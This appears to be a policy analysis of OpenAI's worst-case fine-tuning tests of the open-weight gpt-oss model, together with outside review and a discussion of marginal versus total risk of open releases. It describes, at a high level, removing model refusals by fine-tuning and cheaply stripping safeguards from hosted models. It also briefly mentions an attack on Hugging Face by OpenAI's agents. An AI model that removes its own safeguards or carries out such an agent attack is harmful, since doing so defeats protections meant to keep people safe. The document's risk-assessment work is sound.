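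Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. This is somewhat worrying, since an attacker could do both for far less than a million dollars. But it also suggests that the expensive specialist training added less than one might have feared.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran further tests with OpenAI. Four of them were automated and covered work with human pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

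SecureBio also tested the model on longer biological design tasks and agentic tasks, and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, the tuned gpt-oss generally did better across this wider set of tasks than DeepSeek's model without fine-tuning, but was less reliable and went into less depth than o3. This gap is consistent with the near-tie on the automated tests, because a model can answer individual questions as well as a stronger one and still make more mistakes over a long task.

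### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity results were more reassuring. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges and kept the professional-level ones for testing. Its score on those rose slightly, but the gain was within the error bars. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. These are simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack and link several steps together. No model solved any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues reported some success with hints, but OpenAI reported in the model card that no model succeeded even with hints. The two sets of results came from different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers had no human results for comparison but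 expected that a security professional could solve every range and most of the CTFs.

Removing refusals and adding a browser helped the attacker in biology, but neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking exercise in these tests. The tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. The researchers had blocked websites that gave away the solutions and saw no cheating.

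Most failures came from general weaknesses in how the model carried out tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. More training on hacking did little to correct these problems. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, including letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

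An attacker can also simply try again. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional CTFs. They used a modified version of the pass@k formula behind Meta's 75% rule:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much new attempts differ from earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the usual one for independent attempts. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt adds less to the chance of success.

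If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones, because the square root of 367 is about 19. A model would then need a success rate of roughly 7% per attempt to reach 75%. If α were 0.6 and the success rate stayed the same, fewer than 140 attempts would be enough. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on α.

Wallace and colleagues called their own calculation naive, and it may involve a long extrapolation, since OpenAI ran each CTF only 16 times for the scores in the model card. The exact figure of 367 therefore deserves little weight. It matters more whether an attacker can make hundreds of attempts without being noticed. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could do so, but each attempt against a live network would risk detection.

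### The inference from o3

Wallace and colleagues did not claim to settle whether gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, made that judgment. The reasoning that connects the results to its conclusion is roughly this:

1. After fine-tuning for harm, gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 in biology or cybersecurity.
2. o3 is below High in both areas.
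3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss is therefore below High in both areas.

On every hacking test, o3 matched or beat gpt-oss, which is good evidence that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 in that area. The evidence for biology is a little weaker. The SecureBio result is an average of four tests, so gpt-oss could have been better than o3 at one skill and worse at another. Some of OpenAI's error bars were also several points wide, too wide to distinguish two similar models. Still, o3 led on nearly all the internal tests, even though gpt-oss had special training.

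The claim that o3 is below High is harder to check. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in all three areas. This seems right for cybersecurity, since o3 could not complete even an easy cyber range without help. In biology, o3 was much closer to the High threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

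OpenAI's conclusion on biology therefore depends heavily on troubleshooting, and also on which expert baseline is used. On Tacit Knowledge, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, but none matched the consensus score of 80%, which OpenAI calculated from the experts' most common answers. Anyone who used the consensus score as the standard would place o3 further from the threshold than METR did.

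OpenAI's o3 may have been only just below the High threshold in biology. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology. If o3 was that close, a fine-tuned gpt-oss at about the same level was too, and a small error in measuring either model could change whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss counted as High.

OpenAI's way of classifying models also complicates its comparison of gpt-oss with o3. Wallace and colleagues described the decision about a release as a "holistic process" that takes into account test results, threat models and the safeguards available. OpenAI could monitor o3 and close the accounts of people who misused it, but it can do neither for gpt-oss. It can therefore apply its judgment of o3 to an open-weight model with the same test scores only if that judgment concerned capability alone and did not depend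 on those protections.

OpenAI defines High by what novices can do with a model's help, but its tests measure what the model can do by itself. Neither the paper nor the model card reports an experiment in which novices used the tuned gpt-oss, as Meta's volunteers had used Llama 3. Such an experiment could have shown less risk than the tests did, because a model that knows a great deal may be poor at guiding a beginner. It could also have shown more, because a beginner may need help with only one or two steps.

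Some differences between the models favour OpenAI's conclusion. gpt-oss handles only text, so unlike o3 it cannot examine a photograph of a failed experiment. It also often invents facts. When OpenAI asked it questions about people without letting it browse, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. A novice would have trouble spotting such mistakes. OpenAI's inference is strong for cybersecurity and plausible for biology, though the biology case would be stronger if OpenAI explained more clearly how far o3 was from the High threshold.

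### Whether the test found the worst case

The conclusion so far applies only to the models that OpenAI trained. To claim that no capable attacker could raise gpt-oss to High, OpenAI also has to show that its researchers got about as much out of the model as an attacker could.

Wallace said the test aimed to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the possible harms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenAI warned in the model card that the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the test is better understood as a serious attempt to find the worst case, though an attacker might still exceed its results.

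The attempt probably came fairly close. OpenAI used its own training methods, which were among the best in the world, and biology data that would have taken more expertise to assemble than most novices have. The researchers also checked whether the model would do better if it used more computing power to answer questions. On the Tacit Knowledge test, they had it answer each question many times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

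Wallace and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their testing. Their training sets were fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. The hacking set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used basic tools, although other researchers had found that AI agents are better at hacking when one part of the system keeps track of the plan and delegates tasks to the others. An attacker could also combine gpt-oss with other models.

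The weakness in the tools matters most for cybersecurity. Because gpt-oss failed mainly by planning poorly and managing its time badly, software that handled planning and timing for it might help more than further training on hacking. Developers have commercial reasons to build such software for harmless agents, and an attacker could use it too. OpenAI's results may therefore become outdated even if nobody tries to make gpt-oss more dangerous.

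The researchers also added knowledge only by fine-tuning a finished model. They did not resume pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. An attacker could resume it with the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this might make the model more dangerous than their own training had, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

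A smaller concern is that OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b instead of the released one. OpenAI reported that the two versions had similar abilities, and the model card's results for the released version broadly agree. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, but that model is weaker on most benchmarks and would probably have been less dangerous.

Harmless work could also produce a more dangerous model. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the weights. An attacker could start from that model and benefit from training that cost far more than the attacker's assumed budget. OpenAI had not asked its reviewers to consider this case. This scenario may be more realistic than a criminal group spending millions of dollars, because companies have legitimate reasons to make models better at biology.

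### How much data filtering protected gpt-oss

OpenAI removed hazardous biology material from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and it cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to check whether halving the biology data had made a difference. The two models had similar general abilities, but OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests once they had removed its refusals, but the two models did about equally well.

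The result suggests that halving the data achieved little. Wallace and colleagues also found this encouraging, since an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology might gain little from it. That inference is reasonable for the general biology that OpenAI halved, but not for the hazardous documents it removed, because the comparison did not isolate their effect. A model may need only half of the available textbooks to learn ordinary biology and still lack a rare piece of dangerous knowledge that no textbook contains.

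The comparison is also not a controlled experiment. OpenAI built gpt-oss and o4-mini separately, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. For a controlled test, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the material and one without, then have someone try to make both dangerous. Doing this with gpt-oss-120b would have meant paying for a second large training run, but OpenAI could have used a much smaller model.

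Bengio et al. and Casper et al. report mixed findings on filtering. These findings may be compatible, because removing nearly all the training data on a narrow subject is a much stronger measure than halving the data on a broad one.

Filtering training data is less useful when a model can search the web, because the model may find some of what its developer removed. Browsing was one of the main reasons the tuned gpt-oss did well in biology. Filtering should help most with knowledge that is hard to find online or that a model can use only after learning a lot about the subject. OpenAI has not shown how much protection filtering provides for gpt-oss.

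### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They read an early draft of the paper and confidential details of the training, and could question the researchers for an hour. METR published its own account in October 2025.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The results and transcripts METR initially saw came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried the method earlier. METR gave its advice before OpenAI ran the main experiments on gpt-oss, so the advice could still improve the method but was not a check on the final results.

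METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed errors that had made scores too high, then retested every model | Carried out |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Carried out |
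| Show how scores change with more computing power at the time of answering | Published graphs | Carried out |
| State what money, skills and data the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper | Carried out |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Carried out |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria | Partly addressed |

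Several of these changes made the test harder for OpenAI to pass. For example, training on material like ProtocolQA gave gpt-oss its best chance of scoring well on the test that mattered most for the threshold. The model still fell short of the experts, which is stronger evidence that it was below the threshold than the same result would have been without that training.

OpenAI listed 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. These totals do not quite match METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, the other two reviewers made only five, yet six of theirs would have to be urgent to reach OpenAI's total of 12. OpenAI also counted nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, possibly because METR counted the criteria for High as only partly addressed.

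OpenAI gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations, none of which was among METR's six. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this for hacking and expected little gain elsewhere. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. This was the more cautious choice, because the models had not passed ProtocolQA, and dropping it would have removed a warning sign for later models.

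The reviewers' remaining recommendation was that OpenAI estimate what an attacker could do with two models, asking a stronger hosted model first and turning to gpt-oss only when that model refused. OpenAI replied that the calculation would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless. That is a fair point about the existing tests, but it leaves the risk unmeasured. An attacker might not need gpt-oss to be as good as o3 if it only had to answer the questions o3 refused.

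METR's main remaining concern was the criteria for High. OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to beat or explained why those scores were the right ones. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

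This weakens the case for gpt-oss at the point where it most needs support, because outsiders can see that the tuned model scored about as well as o3 in biology, but not how far either was from High. Fixing thresholds in advance stops a company from moving them after seeing the results, but outsiders can't confirm that a company did this unless someone independent holds a copy. METR suggested that developers could share their thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before testing begins.

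METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR said that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to how the criteria for High differed between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, which is an ordinary reason, but the deletion removed information about the criteria, which readers needed most.

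### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI released two more open-weight models on 29 October 2025. These versions of gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, sort content according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning on them. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) argues that the earlier results still applied because the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

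The conclusion is sensible, but the absence of new data is not the best reason for it. Most of the danger OpenAI found in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, neither of which requires new biology data from the developer. A better reason is that anyone could already download the original gpt-oss and train it much more heavily than OpenAI had trained the new versions. An attacker would have little reason to prefer a model that specialises in sorting content.

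In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported. OpenAI described it as a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. OpenAI has much less reason to test whether such a limited tool could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Neither release included a more powerful general model for OpenAI to test. On a Hugging Face page that also lists the gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI calls gpt-oss-120b its most advanced open model. Between 9 July and 4 November 2026, OpenAI listed launches of several new GPT models but described none of them as open-weight.

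OpenAI could clear gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, but that argument would not work for a new open model that surpassed o3. OpenAI would have to measure the new model directly against the High threshold or compare it with a stronger model shown to be below that threshold. In biology, such a model may be hard to find because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and wrote that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

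## Added risk and total risk

OpenAI made two claims about gpt-oss, and either could be true without the other. On absolute risk, it judged that the model stayed below the High threshold even after fine-tuning for harm. On marginal risk, it judged that the model added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Google and Meta have also made claims about marginal risk, but the three companies measure it against different baselines.

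To define the terms exactly, let R(S) be the harm one would expect over the next year if people had a set of tools S. The set includes textbooks, search engines and every AI model that people can reach. When a company releases a model m:

absolute risk = R(S + m)

marginal risk = R(S + m) − R(S)

Nobody can calculate R, so companies use test scores as a stand-in. A company still has to judge what belongs in the baseline, S, before it can claim that its marginal risk is low. If it claims that its absolute risk is low, it has to judge how much harm is too much, and a danger threshold is meant to set that limit.

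Marginal risk also depends on release timing. If two companies release equally dangerous models a week apart, the first model accounts for nearly all the added risk. If they release them on the same day, each company can truthfully say that its own model made almost no difference because the other's was available anyway.

### What each company counts as already available

Google's baseline for the first Gemma was any larger system that people could use, and for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 it was larger open models.

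OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both current open-weight models and its own hosted model, o3. Wallace and colleagues explained that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were out. This reasoning is only partly convincing. If safeguards won't hold, it makes sense to ask whether the release adds risk, but because nobody can undo it, there is also good reason to worry about total risk.

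OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to assess both marginal and absolute risk. It included o3 in the marginal-risk baseline because attackers might already have been able to jailbreak it, and used it as a reference point for absolute risk because OpenAI had placed it below High. A gpt-oss score no higher than o3's supports both conclusions, but the one about marginal risk assumes that attackers can actually get around o3's safeguards, and the one about absolute risk assumes that OpenAI classified o3 correctly.

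Meta uses two baselines in its 2026 framework. To be on its list of catastrophes, an outcome must be "net new", which requires that nobody could cause it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". In Meta's uplift studies, however, the control group may use existing AI models.

If a competitor's open model already lets amateurs make a toxin, that outcome stays on Meta's list, but an uplift study may find that Meta's model gives them no additional help.

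In its cyber scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack has become much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Its glossary defines frontier AI as a model that Meta itself is developing, so, read literally, the baseline includes every competitor's model. Meta probably did not intend this.

### One score and several verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the baseline. A test measures, from 0 to 100, how well a novice carries out a dangerous procedure with a given kind of help. The danger threshold is 60, and a company treats a gain of 10 points or more as serious. A novice using the company's new open-weight model, fine-tuned for harm, scores 55.

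| Baseline | Baseline score | What the new model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and the internet, without AI | 20 | 35 points | Serious |
| Best hosted model, with working safeguards | 30 | 25 points | Serious |
| Best open model a year ago | 38 | 17 points | Serious |
| Best open model today | 53 | 2 points | Small |
| Best hosted model, with safeguards removed | 58 | Nothing | None |

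The new model is the same in every row. A company could honestly justify publishing it by choosing one of the last two baselines, while a critic could honestly object by choosing one of the others.

For a release decision today, the best existing open model is usually the fairest comparison, because an attacker would otherwise download that model. A hosted model with its safeguards removed is a worse comparison, because the company can still close an attacker's account.

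These comparisons don't show whether the new model is too dangerous. It scores 55, below the threshold of 60. If the new model and the best open model each scored ten points higher, the new model would still add only two points, but its score of 65 would be above the threshold.

### Ten small steps

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on the same test, 20 points below the threshold. A company releases a model that scores 42 and reasonably calls the difference small. A competitor then compares its own model, which scores 44, with that one and releases it for the same reason. If each release adds 2 points, the tenth reaches the threshold. Five companies each releasing two such models a year would bring open models to the threshold in a year, even though each company judged its own increases to be small.

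Total risk can grow through a series of small additions because the baseline moves up with every release. Each developer counts only the risk its own model adds, and nobody is responsible for the total. A developer might not even detect the risk it adds. Wallace and colleagues reported error bars several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so a real gain of two points could be mistaken for no gain ten times in a row.

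gpt-oss itself may have been one such step, and not an especially small one. On SecureBio's automated biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored 3 to 5 points above the best open-weight competitor tested. At that rate, four to seven releases would cover 20 points.

Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, but wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. OpenAI partly guarded against this by also requiring gpt-oss to be below its High threshold. Google's original argument for Gemma had no such limit, and neither does the part of Meta's case for Muse Glimmer that compares it with larger open models.

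The example assumes that every two-point increase adds the same amount of harm, which is unlikely. A model that gets a novice through nine of the ten steps in a procedure may cause no deaths, while a slightly better one that gets them through the tenth may cause many. In that case, the marginal risk of the last release is large even though its score is only slightly higher, and a company that looks only at scores will miss that risk.

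### Whether withholding a model achieves anything

The usual reply is that a company gains nothing by withholding a model that others match, because attackers will use the other model and everyone else will lose the benefits of the new one. In terms of the formula, if S already contains an equally capable open model, R(S + m) is hardly greater than R(S).

Mark Zuckerberg made a related argument about Chinese models in August 2026, when he said that restricting access to foreign open models was not an effective way for the United States to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In a joint report published that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative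 at the price and performance buyers wanted. The committee worried more about dependence on China than about weapons, but its findings support the claim that capable open models would still be available even if American developers held back.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models may shift risk without reducing it, because people who lose access turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western regulation, where fewer people can see what they are doing. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but smuggling chips and using a chatbot at work are very different from seeking help with a pathogen. He also points out that researchers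 removed safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents, so people can remove safeguards even when the weights are private. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run the models, but these would take years to spread and would not affect models running on older chips.

The reply is strong for a company that is behind, but it fails for a company about to publish the best open model, because no other open model matches it. It also fails when every company uses it. In the ten-step example, each developer could correctly say that a competitor would soon have taken the same step anyway, but together they would still reach the threshold.

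Withholding a model does delay the risks of its release. If a competitor would have published a similar model two months later, a company that withholds its own gives everyone else two more months to prepare. The delay may matter little for one release but a good deal if several companies withhold their models.

### Help for defenders

Another reply is that open models reduce some risks while adding others. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. The companies accepted that the models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need AI as capable as their attackers', according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of the signatories sell or depend on open models. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, did not sign.

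The best specific example of openness helping defence is Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News, the company tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work as an apparent attempt to exploit a system. It used open-weight models instead. Safeguards can also do harm when they block investigators along with attackers, and open weights give investigators a way around them.

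CBS News also describes a case that favours closed models, because a developer of open weights would probably never have known about the misuse. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Companies can also help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted some of their best hacking models to selected partners, so that those partners can find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread. This favours large, well-connected firms, and a small company under attack may not get access. Its value also depends on how long open models take to catch up, because defenders' head start lasts roughly that long.

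### Rivals that OpenAI did not fine-tune

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful but did not do the same to the three Chinese models it used for comparison. This strengthens its conclusion about marginal risk, because the same training would probably have raised the other models' scores and made gpt-oss appear to add even less risk.

The comparison is less reassuring about total risk. OpenAI tested the three existing open models without the extra training it gave gpt-oss, so their scores understate how dangerous they already were. Any of the three might have passed o3 after the same training, and the ecosystem may have been closer to High in 2025 than OpenAI's charts suggested. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to train every comparison model, which is understandable, but as a result nobody knew how much risk open models already posed when gpt-oss was released.

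Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, to the other open models as published, which was a more even comparison. On most of the biology tests, at least one competitor scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the competitors by a statistically significant margin, so unequal fine-tuning cannot explain its lead. gpt-oss therefore improved most on existing open models in practical troubleshooting, the skill on which OpenAI's case for staying below High depended most.

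### How far behind open models are in 2026

The baseline has risen considerably since OpenAI made its comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

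In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

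It is unclear whether the gap has kept shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not show that open models fell further behind between July and October. A lag of four to seven months is a fair summary.

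The lag on individual tasks can differ greatly from the average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not block the exploit writing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

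Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found a smaller gap when it had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use completed about 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. But an attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

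Open models scored highest in a November test by the security firm A Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, while the best closed model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%. Each set held 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw per run, and the test included no Anthropic models. Even so, the results give little reason to think that someone looking for flaws in ordinary websites needs a closed model.

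Less evidence is available for biology. The most useful published scores are probably those in Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, where Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark on three of six tests. Kimi K3 also scored 81.9% on ProtocolQA, while every model in OpenAI's study scored below 42%. These scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI had rewritten the test to require short written answers.

### The gpt-oss comparisons, repeated today

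In OpenAI's 2025 comparisons, gpt-oss slightly led other open models in biology, but several much stronger ones have since appeared. Someone who wanted the most dangerous open model for biology or hacking would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss unless they needed one that runs on modest hardware, so its marginal risk today is close to zero.

Repeating the comparison with o3 today would give much the same result, since neither model has changed, though better software for running AI agents might raise both scores. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss is below the High threshold still seems reasonable, with the same uncertainty about biology as before.

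A developer could not reuse the argument for a new open-weight model, because the model would have to be well ahead of o3 to add anything to the best open models of 2026. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones by four months to a year, they would have matched ChatGPT agent's general ability between November 2025 and July 2026. A developer that filtered its training data thoroughly might have produced a model with that general ability but less skill in biology. Still, some open models may already have reached High in biology without anyone having tested them against OpenAI's definition.

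The argument from successive releases is therefore no longer hypothetical. A company could release a model slightly better than Kimi K3 and accurately report a small marginal risk, even if the model exceeded the threshold that OpenAI required gpt-oss to stay below.

### American government tests

An outside body could track total risk where individual companies do not. The US government decided not to do this for American open models before their release. On 4 August 2026 the Trump administration told AI developers that it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models, according to two sources in CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The administration had designed the tests for models with sophisticated hacking abilities. It discussed the unpublished rules that day with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

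*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework exempted American companies' open models and asked only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities to submit them for testing before release. The tests were voluntary, but industry executives said that skipping them would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

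Marginal risk could justify exempting open models that are months behind closed ones in hacking, because the government will already have seen similar abilities in a closed model and its testers' time is better spent on the newest ones. But the exemption as reported covers all open models, however capable. It also gets the priorities wrong, since open models most need testing before release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open weights in other circumstances, when it and AISI jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3.

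The administration does not appear to have reversed the exemption since August, and its ability to test models is, if anything, more doubtful now. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. If the centre did begin testing American open models, the public might not learn the results before the weights could be downloaded.

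## The same models judged by each company's test

Google, Meta and OpenAI applied their tests to different models in different years, so it is hard to tell from the releases which test is strictest. To make comparison easier, this section applies each test to the same four invented models, which have invented scores. The verdicts are inferences from the companies' published rules and reports.

Google's test combines its below-frontier argument, its published evaluations of Gemma and its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta has two tests, its February 2025 and April 2026 frameworks. OpenAI's is the fine-tuning test it ran on gpt-oss under the rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

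Some of these rules may soon be out of date. Meta judged Muse Spark Open under a newly named framework in October. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The four models

This section scores the four models on the invented test from the earlier examples of added risk, now applied to a biological procedure. As before, a novice with only books and the internet scores 20 out of 100, a gain of 10 points is serious, and the danger threshold is 60. That threshold stands in for Google's Critical Capability Level, Meta's high risk level and OpenAI's High capability, although the real definitions differ.

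- Pocket is a small general model that its developer distilled from a closed one. The closed model scores 75 without its safeguards, but Pocket scores only 45 even after fine-tuning for harm.
- Specialist is a small general-purpose model that does most things badly. Its developer trained it heavily on biology for use in laboratories, and it rarely refuses a biology question.
- Follower refuses dangerous requests, but it passes the threshold once someone removes its refusals. A rival has already published an open model that scores slightly higher.
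- Dormant is a large model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, whose developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. It is harmless as published and knows little that is dangerous, but an attacker can teach it the missing material.

| Score | Pocket | Specialist | Follower | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (best open model 75, best hosted model 90) | 50 | 35 | 74 | 70 |
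| Danger test, as published | 22 | 64 | 25 | 21 |
| Danger test, refusals removed | 40 | 66 | 63 | 36 |
| Danger test, after fine-tuning for harm | 45 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Best existing open model, after the same fine-tuning | 53 | 53 | 68 | 53 |

In each case, the developer also has a hosted model that scores 58 without refusals, and has already judged this model to be just below the threshold. Pocket's parent is the developer's only existing model that scores higher.

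### Pocket, the distilled model

Google could publish Pocket on its original argument, because stronger open models already exist and tests of Pocket itself would find little danger. It could not use its shortcut of testing a stronger model instead, because the model Pocket was derived from exceeds the threshold.

Meta's 2025 framework covered only the most advanced models, so it would not prevent Pocket's release. Even if Meta applied the framework to Pocket, it would still allow the release, because a novice does better with the best open model than with Pocket.

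In 2026 Meta defined frontier AI partly by comparison with its own existing models. Pocket is weaker than its parent, so it falls outside the definition, as Muse Glimmer did. Pocket is probably also not covered by a rule in the April framework, under which Meta presumes that a minor modification of a frontier model has the same risk rating as the original. Meta's examples of modifications are fine-tuning, supporting software and added tools, which all start from the existing model, while a distilled model has its own weights. If distillation did count as a minor modification, Pocket would be presumed high-risk.

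OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model distilled from one that is below the High threshold. Pocket's parent is above it, so OpenAI would have to test Pocket directly, and the test would include fine-tuning because OpenAI planned to publish the weights. Pocket scores 45, which is below the threshold and lower than the scores of both the hosted model and the best open model, so OpenAI could publish it.

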